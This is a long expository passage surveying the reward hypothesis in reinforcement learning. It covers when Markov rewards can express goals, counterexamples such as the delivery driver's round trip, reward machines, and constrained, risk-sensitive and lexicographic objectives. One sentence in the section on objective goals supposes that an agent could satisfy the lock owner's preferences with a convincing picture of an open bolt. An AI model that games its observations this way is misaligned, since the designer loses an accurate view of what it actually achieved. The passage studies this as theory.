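He also shows that if a goal satisfying his axioms has a best policy, then for any fixed discount factor γ below 1 there is a reward under which that policy is still best and has the right value. But the reward may rank the other policies in the wrong order, as it does in the cliff example. This may not matter to a designer who can find the best policy, but it matters a great deal to a tester, who must compare agents that are rarely optimal.

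### The reward multiplier

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar formula from an axiom that is easier to interpret, which they call memorylessness. It says that the past does not affect which of two futures is better. If the agent is in a certain state and prefers one future to another, it has the same preference however it got there. Added to the original four axioms, this gives

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + m(t) · u(h)

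where m(t) is a positive number called the reward multiplier. It plays the part of the discount factor but may be greater than 1. For example, putting on your glasses at the start of a film might double the value of everything that follows.

A plain sum, in which every multiplier is 1, requires a stronger axiom called additivity. Suppose a journey has two parts, and the second can be by ferry or by train. If you prefer the ferry, memorylessness requires that you prefer it whatever the first part was like. Additivity also requires that you always prefer it by the same amount. Under an even stronger axiom, only the first and last states matter. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh think this axiom suits chess and freestyle swimming but not gymnastics or diving, where judges score how the athlete gets to the end.

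Bowling and colleagues prove that temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if the discount factor can be any nonnegative number, and to additivity if it is fixed at 1. The first equivalence needs a small correction when the factor is exactly 0. A step that ends the game makes all futures after it equally good, even if one would be better without that step, which violates memorylessness as first stated. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, amend the axiom to allow such steps.

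A more substantial disagreement is whether to allow factors above 1. Earlier economists argued against them because utility would grow without limit if a step with such a factor could be repeated indefinitely. Pitis replies that the repetition may be impossible. It makes no sense to ask how much a chess program values opening with the same pawn move forever, and nobody can keep putting on glasses they are already wearing. He allows factors above 1 as long as the agent discounts the future in the long run. The Markov Reward Theorem excludes them, so it leaves out some goals that he considers rational.

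The two groups agree on the mathematics but differ over how much Sutton's phrase "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal" includes. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that expected cumulative reward may not be enough to express memoryless preferences, because the agent needs the multiplier as an additional signal. Bowling and colleagues count variable discounting as part of the "cumulative sum", so they regard the hypothesis as covering the same kind of goal. Read literally, "a received scalar signal" is one number per step, whereas a reward r(t) with a variable discount γ(t) requires two.

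When the multiplier is below 1, a reward alone can be enough. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that we can replace discounting with a chance that the interaction ends. For example, step x could give a reward of 1 and then end the interaction half the time. But this changes the environment, and the owner of a lock may not be free to make it end the interaction at random.

### The agent's goals and the designer's

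The goals discussed so far are subjective, meaning they are defined by preferences about the agent's own observations and actions. An objective goal is defined by preferences about what the designer observes.

The theorem also holds when the designer's observations replace the agent's. Suppose the owner of the lock can see the bolt, while the agent sees only the display. If her preferences about what she sees satisfy the five axioms, a reward that depends on her latest observation expresses them. The agent may be unable to calculate this reward from what it sees.

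To keep to one number per step, Bowling and colleagues have the designer discount each reward before sending it. For three x's in a row, she sends 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to u(xxx) = 1.75. The agent then only has to add up the rewards it receives. But the designer has to keep track of the product of the discount factors so far, because the third x earns a smaller reward than the first even though the step is the same. This is still much easier than remembering the entire history.

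A designer can also choose to observe more. If the friend watches a scoreboard that shows the player's lead before and after each round, her goal fits the theorem, because the scoreboard displays the past information that her goal depends on. Some goals that seem to require a long memory therefore require only a fuller description of the current situation.

An objective goal is still about observations, not the world itself, so an agent could satisfy the owner's preferences with a convincing picture of an open bolt.

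### Irrational people

One objection to the theorem is that people violate its axioms. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have documented how human choices depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. If people have goals but their choices don't fit the axioms, the theorem seems not to cover human goals, which are the ones we know best.

Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it well. A chess player who blunders still wants to win, and a reward of 1 for a win expresses what she wants even though her moves don't maximise it. Pitis likewise attributes people's violations of rationality to their limited ability to reason.

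This reply is convincing when we can tell that the person has made a mistake, but less so when she has thought about her choice and stands by it. Bowling and colleagues mention the common case of someone who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but, once the 100 days have passed, would rather take $100 now than wait a day for $110. No choice of rewards and discount factors in their theorem can produce this reversal. Putting the same 100 uneventful days in front of both options multiplies the difference between their values by a number that can't be negative, so their order can't reverse.

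We could call her later impatience a weakness that gets in the way of her real goal, or we could say that her goal is to get money soon, and that "soon" means something different on each day. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here, since we can't tell from her behaviour alone which of her choices are mistakes. The reply therefore protects the theorem from evidence about behaviour. But if we can dismiss any choice that violates the axioms as a mistake, no observation could show that a person's goals violate them.

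### What the theorem settles

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, describe the reward hypothesis as "axiomatically settled", and then argue that living things violate two of the axioms. These claims are compatible because Bowling and colleagues proved only that, under their assumptions, a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the goal satisfies the five axioms. They did not prove that all goals satisfy them. Given those assumptions, any counterexample to the hypothesis must be a goal that breaks an axiom, and goals that involve values that can't be compared, strict constraints or some attitudes to risk may do so.

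A critic can also reject the assumptions. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan suggest that preferences are just one language for describing goals and that there are probably others. Abel also co-wrote "Settling the Reward Hypothesis", so he knows the theorem well. They advise asking, whenever we write down a reward, whether it is appropriate to force the goal to obey the five axioms.

Pitis questions another assumption, that goals are preferences about what actually happens. He asks how we should judge a history in which the agent risked entering a dangerous region but was lucky. Suppose a driver speeds home and arrives safely. If we care only about histories, and hers differs from a careful driver's only in speed, we have to decide whether to penalise the speed itself or only the crashes it sometimes causes. Pitis avoids the problem by defining preferences over a starting state together with a policy,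 which takes into account everything that might have gone wrong. He admits that this makes it hard to find out what anyone prefers, because the objects being compared are so abstract.

The new axiom is also open to doubt. It allows a step to shrink the gap between two futures but not to reverse their order, and habits can reverse it. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the example of someone whose consumption today changes her habits, which changes how much the same future plan is worth to her. After a month of strong coffee, she may dislike the weak coffee she used to prefer. A designer can deal with this by including the habit in the description of each step, just as the scoreboard includes the lead.

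Because that remedy is so general, it is unclear how much the fifth axiom rules out. If we can add anything to the description of a step, we can add the entire history, and then every goal that satisfies the original four axioms has a reward that depends only on the latest step. The fifth axiom therefore restricts goals only once we have fixed what counts as a step. For an agent with limited memory, the world and the agent's design largely fix that in advance.

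## Goals that a step-by-step reward cannot express

A delivery driver goes back and forth between a depot and a shop, which are connected by a coast road and a hill road. The owner of the business wants him to go out by one road and come back by the other, in either order. The driver can easily follow this instruction, but no Markov reward can express it if the state records only his location.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that such tasks exist. They assume a fixed environment with a finite number of states and actions, a known starting state and a constant discount factor. A policy here gives one action for each state, so the driver has four policies, named by the road out and then the road back: coast–coast, coast–hill, hill–coast and hill–hill.

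### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues define a task in three ways:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** The owner accepts coast–hill and hill–coast and rejects the other two.
- **An ordering of policies.** The designer ranks some policies as great, some as good and some as bad, and may leave others unranked.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** The designer ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. For example, the best sequences might reach a goal safely within 30 steps.

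A description of a task should cover more than the best behaviour, because agents often fall short of it. In a grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another, we cannot tell from "reach the goal quickly" whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

A reward expresses an ordering of policies if ranking the policies by their value from the starting state gives the same ordering. It expresses a set of acceptable policies in a strict sense if they all tie for the highest value, and in a looser sense if each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy, even if their values differ.

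Suppose the owner objects only to hill–hill, because it wears out the brakes. She could give a reward of 1 for each trip by the coast and 0 for each trip over the hills. With a discount factor of 0.9, coast–coast is worth 10, coast–hill 5.3, hill–coast 4.7 and hill–hill 0, which satisfies the looser requirement. No reward satisfies the strict requirement, because coast–coast ties with coast–hill only if both roads back earn the same reward, and with hill–coast only if both roads out do. Hill–hill then ties with them too. Even under the looser requirement, a driver who maximises this reward always takes the coast road, although the owner is equally happy with coast–hill and hill–coast.

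### The round trip

The owner's original goal fails even the looser requirement. To see why, suppose some reward ranked coast–hill and hill–coast above the other two policies.

If coast–hill and hill–coast are both optimal, each must consist of best choices at the depot and the shop. Coast–hill takes the coast road from the depot and the hill road from the shop, and hill–coast does the reverse. Both roads are therefore best choices in both places, so coast–coast and hill–hill are optimal too.

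Suppose one of them, say coast–hill, is not optimal. By the policy improvement theorem, we can change its action in a single state and get a policy at least as good. But this change turns coast–hill into either hill–hill or coast–coast. An unacceptable policy is therefore at least as good as an acceptable one, which contradicts the assumption.

In the driver's world, we can also check this by adding up rewards. The value of a policy is proportional to

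reward for the road out + γ · reward for the road back

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, because each of the four possible rewards appears once in each sum. The acceptable policies therefore can't both be better than the unacceptable ones, whatever the discount factor γ. Abel and colleagues add that the task remains inexpressible however the actions move the agent between the two states. The corresponding ordering of trajectories can't be expressed either, for the same reason.

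Bowling and colleagues call this type of counterexample "entailment", because the value of some policies entails something about the value of others. In DeepMind's summary of the 2021 work, Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot that should go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot has been going, which its position doesn't show.

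### A place the driver never goes

The other counterexample depends on a state the agent never reaches. Suppose the driver starts at the depot, where he can stay or drive to the shop. From the shop, he can return by the coast or over the hills. The owner accepts only one policy, in which the driver stays at the depot but would return by the coast if he were ever at the shop.

A driver who follows this policy never leaves the depot, and neither does one who stays there but would return over the hills if away. Both have the same history and receive the same rewards, so no reward can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues call this the steady-state type.

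People care what a security guard would do in a fire, even if no fire ever breaks out, and a designer may likewise care about a trip that never happens. One solution is to make the trip happen. If the driver sometimes starts the day at the shop, the owner can give a reward of 1 for staying at the depot, 1 for returning by the coast and 0 for anything else, and the policy she wants is then the only optimal one. But she has changed the environment as well as the reward.

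### Finding a reward or showing that there is none

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a suitable reward for a task in a given environment, or shows that none exists. It starts by calculating how often a policy takes each action in each state on average, with later steps discounted. At γ = 0.9, coast–hill takes the coast road from the depot 5.26 times by this count, and the hill road from the shop 4.74 times. The value of the policy is therefore

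5.26 · reward for coast out + 4.74 · reward for hill back

The rewards are the unknowns, and "this policy is better than that one" is a linear inequality in them. Linear programming can find rewards that satisfy a list of such inequalities, or show that none exist. For a set of acceptable policies under the strict requirement, the procedure makes their values equal and looks for the largest possible gap between that shared value and the values of the other policies. If the largest gap is zero, as it is for the round trip, no reward expresses the task.

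Comparing every pair of policies would take too long, since even ten states and four actions give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies. Abel and colleagues compare the acceptable policies only with their "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. In this example, each acceptable policy has at most 30 of them. These comparisons are enough because we can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, improving it with each change. If every fringe policy is worse than every acceptable one, a series of improvements that starts from an acceptable policy can't leave the acceptable set, so the optimal policy is acceptable. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy must then include a fringe policy, so the starting policy is no better than that fringe policy and is worse than every acceptable one.

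The procedure runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. But that size includes the description of the task, and a complete ordering of policies in this example would have to list all 1,048,576 of them. The polynomial running time also depends on the designer being free to use any numbers as rewards. If she may use only 0 and 1, for instance, the problem for policy orderings becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

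A task may also be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. In Abel and colleagues' example, the action that keeps the agent in place in one environment moves it to the other state in the second, and vice versa. The acceptable behaviour ends in a different state in each environment, so the two environments need opposite rewards for the two states. The proof assumes that reward depends only on the state. Rewarding actions directly would solve this example, but Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for such rewards.

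### How many tasks are expressible

The driver's four policies can form 15 nonempty sets of acceptable policies. Under the strict requirement, a reward can express nine of these, namely the sets that list the permitted roads for each place and leave the driver free to combine them. Under the looser requirement, a reward can express 13, all except "a different road each way" and "the same road both ways".

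Abel and colleagues estimated the share of expressible sets in small random environments, usually with four states and three actions. For each setting, they ran their procedure on 200 random sets, which by default contained two policies each. The share was below 100% in nearly all settings. It was higher under the looser requirement, and it fell as the sets grew larger and, most strikingly, as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may depend on the environments they chose, but they conclude that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived corner cases.

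Random sets of policies are a harsh test, however. If the agent reaches every state whatever it does, two policies that differ in more than one state can't be the only optimal ones, because some mixtures of them would be optimal too. With four states and three actions, each policy differs in a single state from just eight of the other 80, so only a tenth of all pairs can be the only optimal policies. Someone who accepts two very different policies often has a reason that makes some of their mixtures acceptable as well. The experiments therefore show that many conceivable tasks are inexpressible, but they don't measure how common such tasks are among those people actually want.

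In another experiment, Abel and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent on the grid with the goal and the fire, where it slipped sideways in 35% of its moves. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, an agent following either one would move in a safe direction and rely on slipping to make progress. With a reward that the procedure had designed for these policies, the agent quickly learned one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. Even a natural-looking reward may therefore favour policies other than those the designer intended.

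### Whether the counterexamples refute the hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues reply that both counterexamples violate their stated conditions. They assume that preferences between policies depend only on the histories the policies produce, but the steady-state example ranks one policy above another that produces identical histories. The round trip violates their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, under which placing the same step before two futures can't reverse their order. The owner prefers the hill road back after taking the coast road out, and the coast road back after taking the hill road out. If she prefers one road back when the return trip is considered alone, one of the outward trips reverses that preference. If she is indifferent, each outward trip creates a preference, which the axiom also forbids.

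This identifies the condition that the owner's goal violates, but it doesn't show that her goal is flawed. She could assign 1 to every round trip that uses both roads and 0 to every other round trip, then rank gambles by their average value. She would then satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

Bowling and colleagues also object to defining goals in terms of behaviour. If a goal is simply a policy, then achieving it requires only carrying out that policy, which leaves little need for intelligence. This objection is fair when a designer has to list the acceptable policies. It is weaker in the round-trip example, because the owner can state her preference entirely in terms of which trips happen, and a Markov reward still can't express it.

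### Adding memory

The simplest repair is to include in the state the road the driver took. Bowling and colleagues report that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolved the entailment counterexample with a simple procedure for constructing states. For the driver, we can split "at the shop" into "at the shop, having come by the coast" and "at the shop, having come over the hills". The owner then gives a reward of 1 for returning by the other road and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.9, both acceptable policies have a value of about 4.7 and both unacceptable ones have a value of 0.

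Many everyday tasks need only this kind of memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the examples of rewarding an agent for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it, and for serving food only if its hands have stayed clean since they were last washed. The remedy is to add to the agent's state the state of a small automaton, a device that moves between a fixed number of internal states as events occur. An agent that doesn't account for its rewards' dependence on the past will behave suboptimally, so the paper gives algorithms for learning what to remember. An earlier paper, *Rewarding Behaviors*, attaches rewards to logical statements about the past and constructs the extra states automatically.

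Researchers now often use a reward machine, an automaton that also outputs the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the machine keeps just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov, so that standard learning algorithms work again. An ordinary reward machine outputs fixed numbers, such as 1 for delivering gold and 1.1 for platinum, so it can't represent rewards that vary at random. The paper introduces stochastic reward machines to represent them.

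An ordinary reward machine also can't count without limit, as *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) points out. The friend who wanted the coin-game player to finish the evening ahead needs a running count of the player's lead. If the evening has 20 rounds, the lead is between −20 and 20, so a machine with 41 internal states is enough, but no finite machine is enough if the game can go on indefinitely. The paper proposes a more expressive machine for tasks that require counting.

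*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that adding a memory of the last H steps to the state can increase the number of states to the order of (number of original states + number of actions)^H. With ten original states, four actions and six steps, that is about 7.5 million. But for combining objectives with different discount factors, the problem the paper studies, one extra number per objective is enough.

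Adding memory to the state seems to save the reward hypothesis in the driver's case, because the extra memory is a single fact that he already knows and the reward stays simple. But if the state has to contain the whole history, the hypothesis adds very little to utility theory. Abel and colleagues fixed the states in advance for a related reason. They doubt that it is reasonable to ask an agent to learn rewards based on arbitrary histories, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

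Even unlimited memory does not make every task expressible. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the driver starts at the depot or the shop, and his history ends after one trip. The owner has hundreds of drivers who all follow the same policy, and she wants to spread the traffic, so she prefers policies that choose different roads from the two places. Each driver's history contains only his one trip, so even a perfect record of it doesn't show which road he would have taken from the other place. The two sums are equal again, so no reward based on a driver's own history can express her goal.

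This goal violates independence, one of the original four axioms. The owner prefers coast–hill to coast–coast, and these policies differ only in what happens if the driver starts at the shop, so by independence she must prefer the hill road from the shop. She also prefers hill–coast to hill–hill, so by the same reasoning she must prefer the coast road from the shop, which is a contradiction. The reward hypothesis therefore still rules out some goals even with full memory, because goals must still satisfy the original four axioms.

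### Other ways to state a goal

A designer can also state the goal in a form other than a discounted sum of rewards. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares every pair of 17 such forms. One form can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The policies may act at random but depend only on the current state, and the discount factor is constant.

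| Way of stating the goal | What it measures | A ranking it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Discounted sum of rewards for single steps | Different roads out and back above the same road both ways |
| Reward machine | Discounted sum of rewards from a finite automaton | Never leaving the depot above all other policies, which tie |
| Long-run average | Average reward per step over an endless run | One policy above another that differs only at the start |
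| Temporal logic | Probability that a statement about the whole history is true | Three policies with certain outcomes, ranked best, middle and worst |
| Any function of the whole history | Average of that function | At least a 50% chance of an outcome, with no credit for more |

The second row depends on how discounting treats rare events. Suppose the driver earns 1 per step until he leaves the depot, and γ is 0.9. His expected discounted reward is 10 if he never leaves, and 9.91 if he has a 0.1% chance of leaving at each step. With discounted rewards, a very small change in policy can change the value only very slightly, even with a reward machine. But on an endless run, a driver with any fixed chance of leaving is certain to leave eventually. The statement "he always stays at the depot" therefore has a probability of 1 for the driver who never leaves and 0 for the other, and a temporal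 logic objective can rank the driver who never leaves above all the others.

Temporal logic, in turn, can't express some goals that ordinary rewards express easily. A statement is either true or false of a history, so it can't rank three guaranteed outcomes as best, middle and worst. Subramani and colleagues found that reward machines, temporal logic, long-run averages and two other forms can each express a ranking that none of the other four can, so there is no single obvious replacement for Markov rewards.

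Subramani and colleagues prove that a designer who can apply any function to the discounted sum before averaging can express everything that a function of the whole history can. In the driver's case, suppose the coast road pays 1, the hill road pays 0 and γ is 0.1. A total of 1.011 then means coast, hill, coast, coast. The digits record the entire route, so the function only has to decode them. Formally the designer is still using a Markov reward, but the function determines how each route is valued. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that such results may have less practical importance because they rely on arbitrary functions.

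Only a direct ranking of all policies can express every goal, and writing one down is rarely practical. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive forms can be tractably optimised in general, though they did not study this systematically.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare this choice to the choice of a language. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the ranking of policies it helps to produce, and two different rewards can have the same meaning, as an active and a passive sentence can. In their informal restatement of the 2021 theorem, every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. This is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, the designer can always give a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the rest. The original theorem shows only that some environments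 have such a set.

Abel and Ho argue that a language for expressing goals must also be judged by what it makes easy. A Markov reward lets an agent calculate the value of a long plan one step at a time. They think much of the history of reward has had more to do with this convenience than with how many goals a reward can express.

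## Several objectives, constraints, risk and incomparable values

An autonomous taxi should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. Bowling and colleagues use this example to introduce a common doubt about the reward hypothesis, that one number may not capture all three aims. Critics also point to goals that involve limits, attitudes to risk, strict priorities or values that we can't compare. Some of these goals only require the reward to depend on more of the history. Others conflict with the axioms of expected utility, so either the goal is irrational or the axioms are too strong.

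### Weighted sums and their limits

The simplest way to combine objectives is to take a weighted sum of their scores. Suppose the taxi has three routes, each scored from 0 to 10 for speed and for safety.

| Route | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 0 |
| Ring road | 4 | 4 |
| Back streets | 0 | 10 |

If speed has a weight of w and safety 1 − w, the motorway scores 10w, the back streets 10(1 − w) and the ring road 4. At least one of the first two always scores 5 or more, so no weights make the ring road best. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that linear weights can miss such compromises, although a passenger may well prefer them.

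But the designer can also get a single number by multiplying speed by safety instead of taking a weighted sum. That gives the ring road a score of 16 and the other routes a score of 0. She can deliver this product as a reward at the end of each trip, and her preferences then satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

If she averages first and multiplies afterwards, her rule violates independence, because a mixture of two routes that score 0 should also score 0. A taxi that tosses a coin between the motorway and the back streets averages 5 for speed and 5 for safety. The product of these averages is 25, which is higher than the ring road's 16, although the product for every actual trip is 0.

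Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study goals that depend on the average total of each of several rewards. They prove that a single Markov reward can rank all policies as such a goal does only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of those totals. Four natural rules therefore have no equivalent reward, except in degenerate cases:

- Maximise the first total, and use the others only to break ties.
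- Maximise whichever total is lowest.
- Reach the required level on as many totals as possible.
- Maximise one total while keeping another above a minimum.

The second rule is degenerate, for example, if the same total is lowest under every policy, because the agent can then ignore the others.

The theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi proved about groups in 1955. Suppose a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's version, objectives take the place of members.

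Bowling and colleagues report two related proofs from 2022. Miura showed that Markov rewards with several components can express strictly more than those with one, and Pitis and colleagues showed that some problems with several objectives cannot be reduced to a single objective. Bowling and colleagues reply that the extra expressiveness requires violating at least one of their axioms.

That drawback may be minor. Suppose an agent discounts speed by 0.9 per step and energy savings by 0.5. At first, it values three units of energy savings more than one unit of speed. Two steps later, the three units are worth 0.75 and the one unit is worth 0.81, so delaying both reverses the agent's preference. This violates temporal γ-indifference, but the agent isn't irrational, and keeping track of the two discounts is enough to repair the reward.

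### Limits on an average

A constrained goal is to maximise one reward while keeping the average of another above some limit. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses twice between L and R.

| History | Total base reward | Total second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent should get as much base reward as possible on average, but the average second reward must not fall below 0. Any option that respects this limit is better than any that doesn't.

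Let A be an equal chance of RL and RR, and let B be LL for certain. A has an average base reward of 0.5 and an average second reward of 0, so it stays within the limit. B has a second reward of −1, which violates the limit, so A is better.

If each option is now mixed equally with RR, the mixture containing A has a base reward of 0.25 and a second reward of 0.5, while the mixture containing B has a base reward of 0.5 and a second reward of 0. Both mixtures satisfy the limit and B's has more base reward, so B's is better, a reversal that violates independence.

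Continuity fails too. A is the same as before, B is now an equal chance of LR and RR, and C is LL. B has an average of 0 for both rewards, so it is worse than A but better than C, because C breaks the limit. Continuity therefore requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. But any mixture that includes C has a negative average second reward, so it is worse than B, and A alone is better than B. Bowling and colleagues use RR as C and call it infeasible, which seems to be a mistake, since RR has a second reward of 1.

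Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows why the designer cannot replace the limit by adding the second reward to the base reward with a suitable weight. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an environment with states and actions.) In his example, an agent starts on the left or on the right. Staying on the right earns 1 under both rewards, and staying on the left earns 0 under both. Moving from left to right earns a base reward of 1 but a second reward of −1. Only the first step counts, and the average second reward must be at least 0.

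Suppose the agent starts on the left 80% of the time. Its best policy is to move from there with probability 1/4. The average base reward is then 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the average second reward is −0.2 + 0.2 = 0. If the second reward has weight λ, moving is worth 1 − λ and staying on the left is worth 0. If λ is below 1, the agent always moves and breaks the limit, and if λ is above 1, it never moves and its average base reward is only 0.2. At λ = 1, every probability of moving gives the same weighted reward, so the agent has no reason to choose 1/4.

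Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each option at random a third of the time, every strategy does equally well, but only playing the same way protects you if the opponent changes strategy. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) develop this idea for a class of goals that includes constrained ones. No fixed Markov reward expresses these goals, but they can be recast as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the rewards.

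The agent must also be allowed to act at random. Szepesvári says this can be hard to justify to customers, who may ask why a die decides what they see on a website. If the designer insists on a policy that never randomises, even checking whether any such policy satisfies the limits is NP-hard.

Bowling and colleagues have a further objection to constrained goals. What the agent should do on the left depends on how likely it was to start on the right, even though it knows by then that it didn't start there. If it was certain to start on the left, it should never move, but if it had a 20% chance of starting on the right, it should sometimes move. This violates what they call "sequential consistency", the principle that the right way to continue after some history doesn't depend on pasts that never happened. They think this principle is much harder to reject than independence.

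This objection is strong for a single agent acting once but weaker for a fleet. If the owner has 1,000 taxis and 200 start on the right, those starts really happen, and it makes sense to let 200 of the other 800 move. She could then express her goal as a utility over the whole fleet's history, with a large penalty for exceeding the limit.

Sequential consistency is open to doubt even for a single decision. In a stock example from decision theory, a mother has one sweet and two children, and would rather toss a coin than give the sweet to either child directly. The coin lands in favour of Anna. Her brother asks for another toss, pointing out that their mother prefers tossing to choosing a child herself. She refuses because he has had his chance. Under sequential consistency, a fair coin that landed in Anna's favour counts the same as a coin that could only have landed that way, but many people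 would side with the mother.

### Risk

Bowling and colleagues also consider an agent that wants a high average reward but dislikes variance. A coin flip gives the agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose it aims to maximize the mean of its total reward minus λ times the variance.

| What the agent chooses | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
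|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 − λ/4 |
| The opposite of the coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When λ is above 2, choosing the opposite of the coin is better, so the agent's best choice depends on the past. If the state doesn't record how the coin landed, a Markov reward always allows an optimal policy that ignores the coin. Adding the coin's result to the state and giving a reward of 1 for choosing the opposite fixes this.

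Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* says instead that the independence axiom excludes risk-sensitive goals. The goal here, which scores the mean total minus λ times its variance, violates both axioms. At λ = 4, a certain total of 1 scores 1, while an equal chance of 1 and 2 scores 0.5. If each option is mixed equally with a certain total of 2, the first becomes an equal chance of 1 and 2, which scores 0.5. The second becomes a 1/4 chance of 1 and a 3/4 chance of 2, which scores 1.75 − 4 × 0.1875 = 1. Mixing has reversed the order, so even a reward that depends on the full history can't rank all policies as this goal does, although it can make the best one optimal.

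This aim is also hard to defend, because the agent gives up reward only to make its total predictable. Always choosing 1 never yields less reward than choosing the opposite of the coin, and it yields more half the time.

People usually dislike risk for a better reason. Skalse and Abate point out that most of us would prefer a certain $900,000 to a 50% chance of $2 million, because the second million benefits us less than the first. If utility is the square root of money, the certain sum has a utility of about 949 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 707. This preference satisfies all four original axioms, because it comes from assigning a number to each outcome and averaging those numbers by probability.

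The square root of a person's total money isn't a Markov reward, because the value of an extra dollar depends on how much the person already has. Someone with no money would take a certain $4 over a 50% chance of $10, since the expected utilities are 2 and 1.58. Someone who already has $100 would take the gamble, since its expected utility is 10.24, against 10.20 for the certain $4. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, the return of one is a rescaled version of the other's, possibly with a constant added. A designer who starts with a reward for money therefore can't find another Markov reward whose return is the square root or the logarithm of the first one's.

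An exception is a tree-shaped environment, where the agent never returns to an earlier state and each state identifies the whole history. The designer can then set whatever rewards the new utility requires. In other environments, she can add the total reward so far to the state. Silver and colleagues claimed that a single reward signal can represent risk-averse utilities. This is true of the square-root utility if the reward can depend on past rewards, but false if it can depend only on the latest step.

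Some attitudes to risk conflict with independence itself, and many thoughtful people hold them. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. But the second pair of options is just the first with an 89% chance of $1 million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing on both sides. By independence, this shouldn't change anyone's preference.

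We could call this a mistake, or we could say that ending up with nothing is worse if you gave up a certain million, and count the regret as part of the outcome. Counting regret this way restores independence, but if we can add such feelings whenever we like, hardly any choice could violate it.

### Strict priorities

Suppose the taxi's owner puts safety strictly first and lets speed decide only between equally safe trips. This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Vamplew and colleagues cite such orderings as examples of goals that no single number can represent.

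The proof assumes that safety can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose some utility function ranked all trips correctly. At each level of safety, there would be a gap between the utility of a slow trip and the higher utility of a fast one. The gaps for different levels can't overlap, because every safer trip must have a higher utility than every less safe one. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there would be at least as many fractions as levels of safety. But the numbers between 0 and 1, unlike the fractions, can't all be listed in a sequence, so no such utility function exists.

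With only two levels of safety, a single number can correctly rank outcomes that are certain. The owner could give 1,000,000 points for a safe arrival and one point for each minute saved. But when outcomes are uncertain, a 1 in 20,000 risk of a crash lowers the expected score by only 50 points, so the taxi would accept it to save an hour. Giving more points for safety only makes the acceptable risk smaller. Under a strict priority for safety, the taxi would accept no added risk to save time, however small, which violates the continuity axiom. Bowling and colleagues credit Melvin Hausner with extending von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory in 1953 by dropping this axiom. The utility of an outcome is then a list of numbers, and we compare the second numbers only if the first are equal.

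Samuel Alexander calls a related problem the "Archimedean trap". Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than any other number. If a minute saved is worth 1 and a life is worth 1,000,000, then 1,000,001 minutes are worth more than the life. Real-valued rewards therefore can't represent an ordering in which no quantity of a lesser good adds up to a greater one.

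Discounting only partly avoids this problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless stream of rewards of 1 is worth 100, so a single reward of 101 received now outweighs it. But if the 101 comes 500 steps later, it is worth about 0.66 now, which is less than the reward of 1 for saving one minute now.

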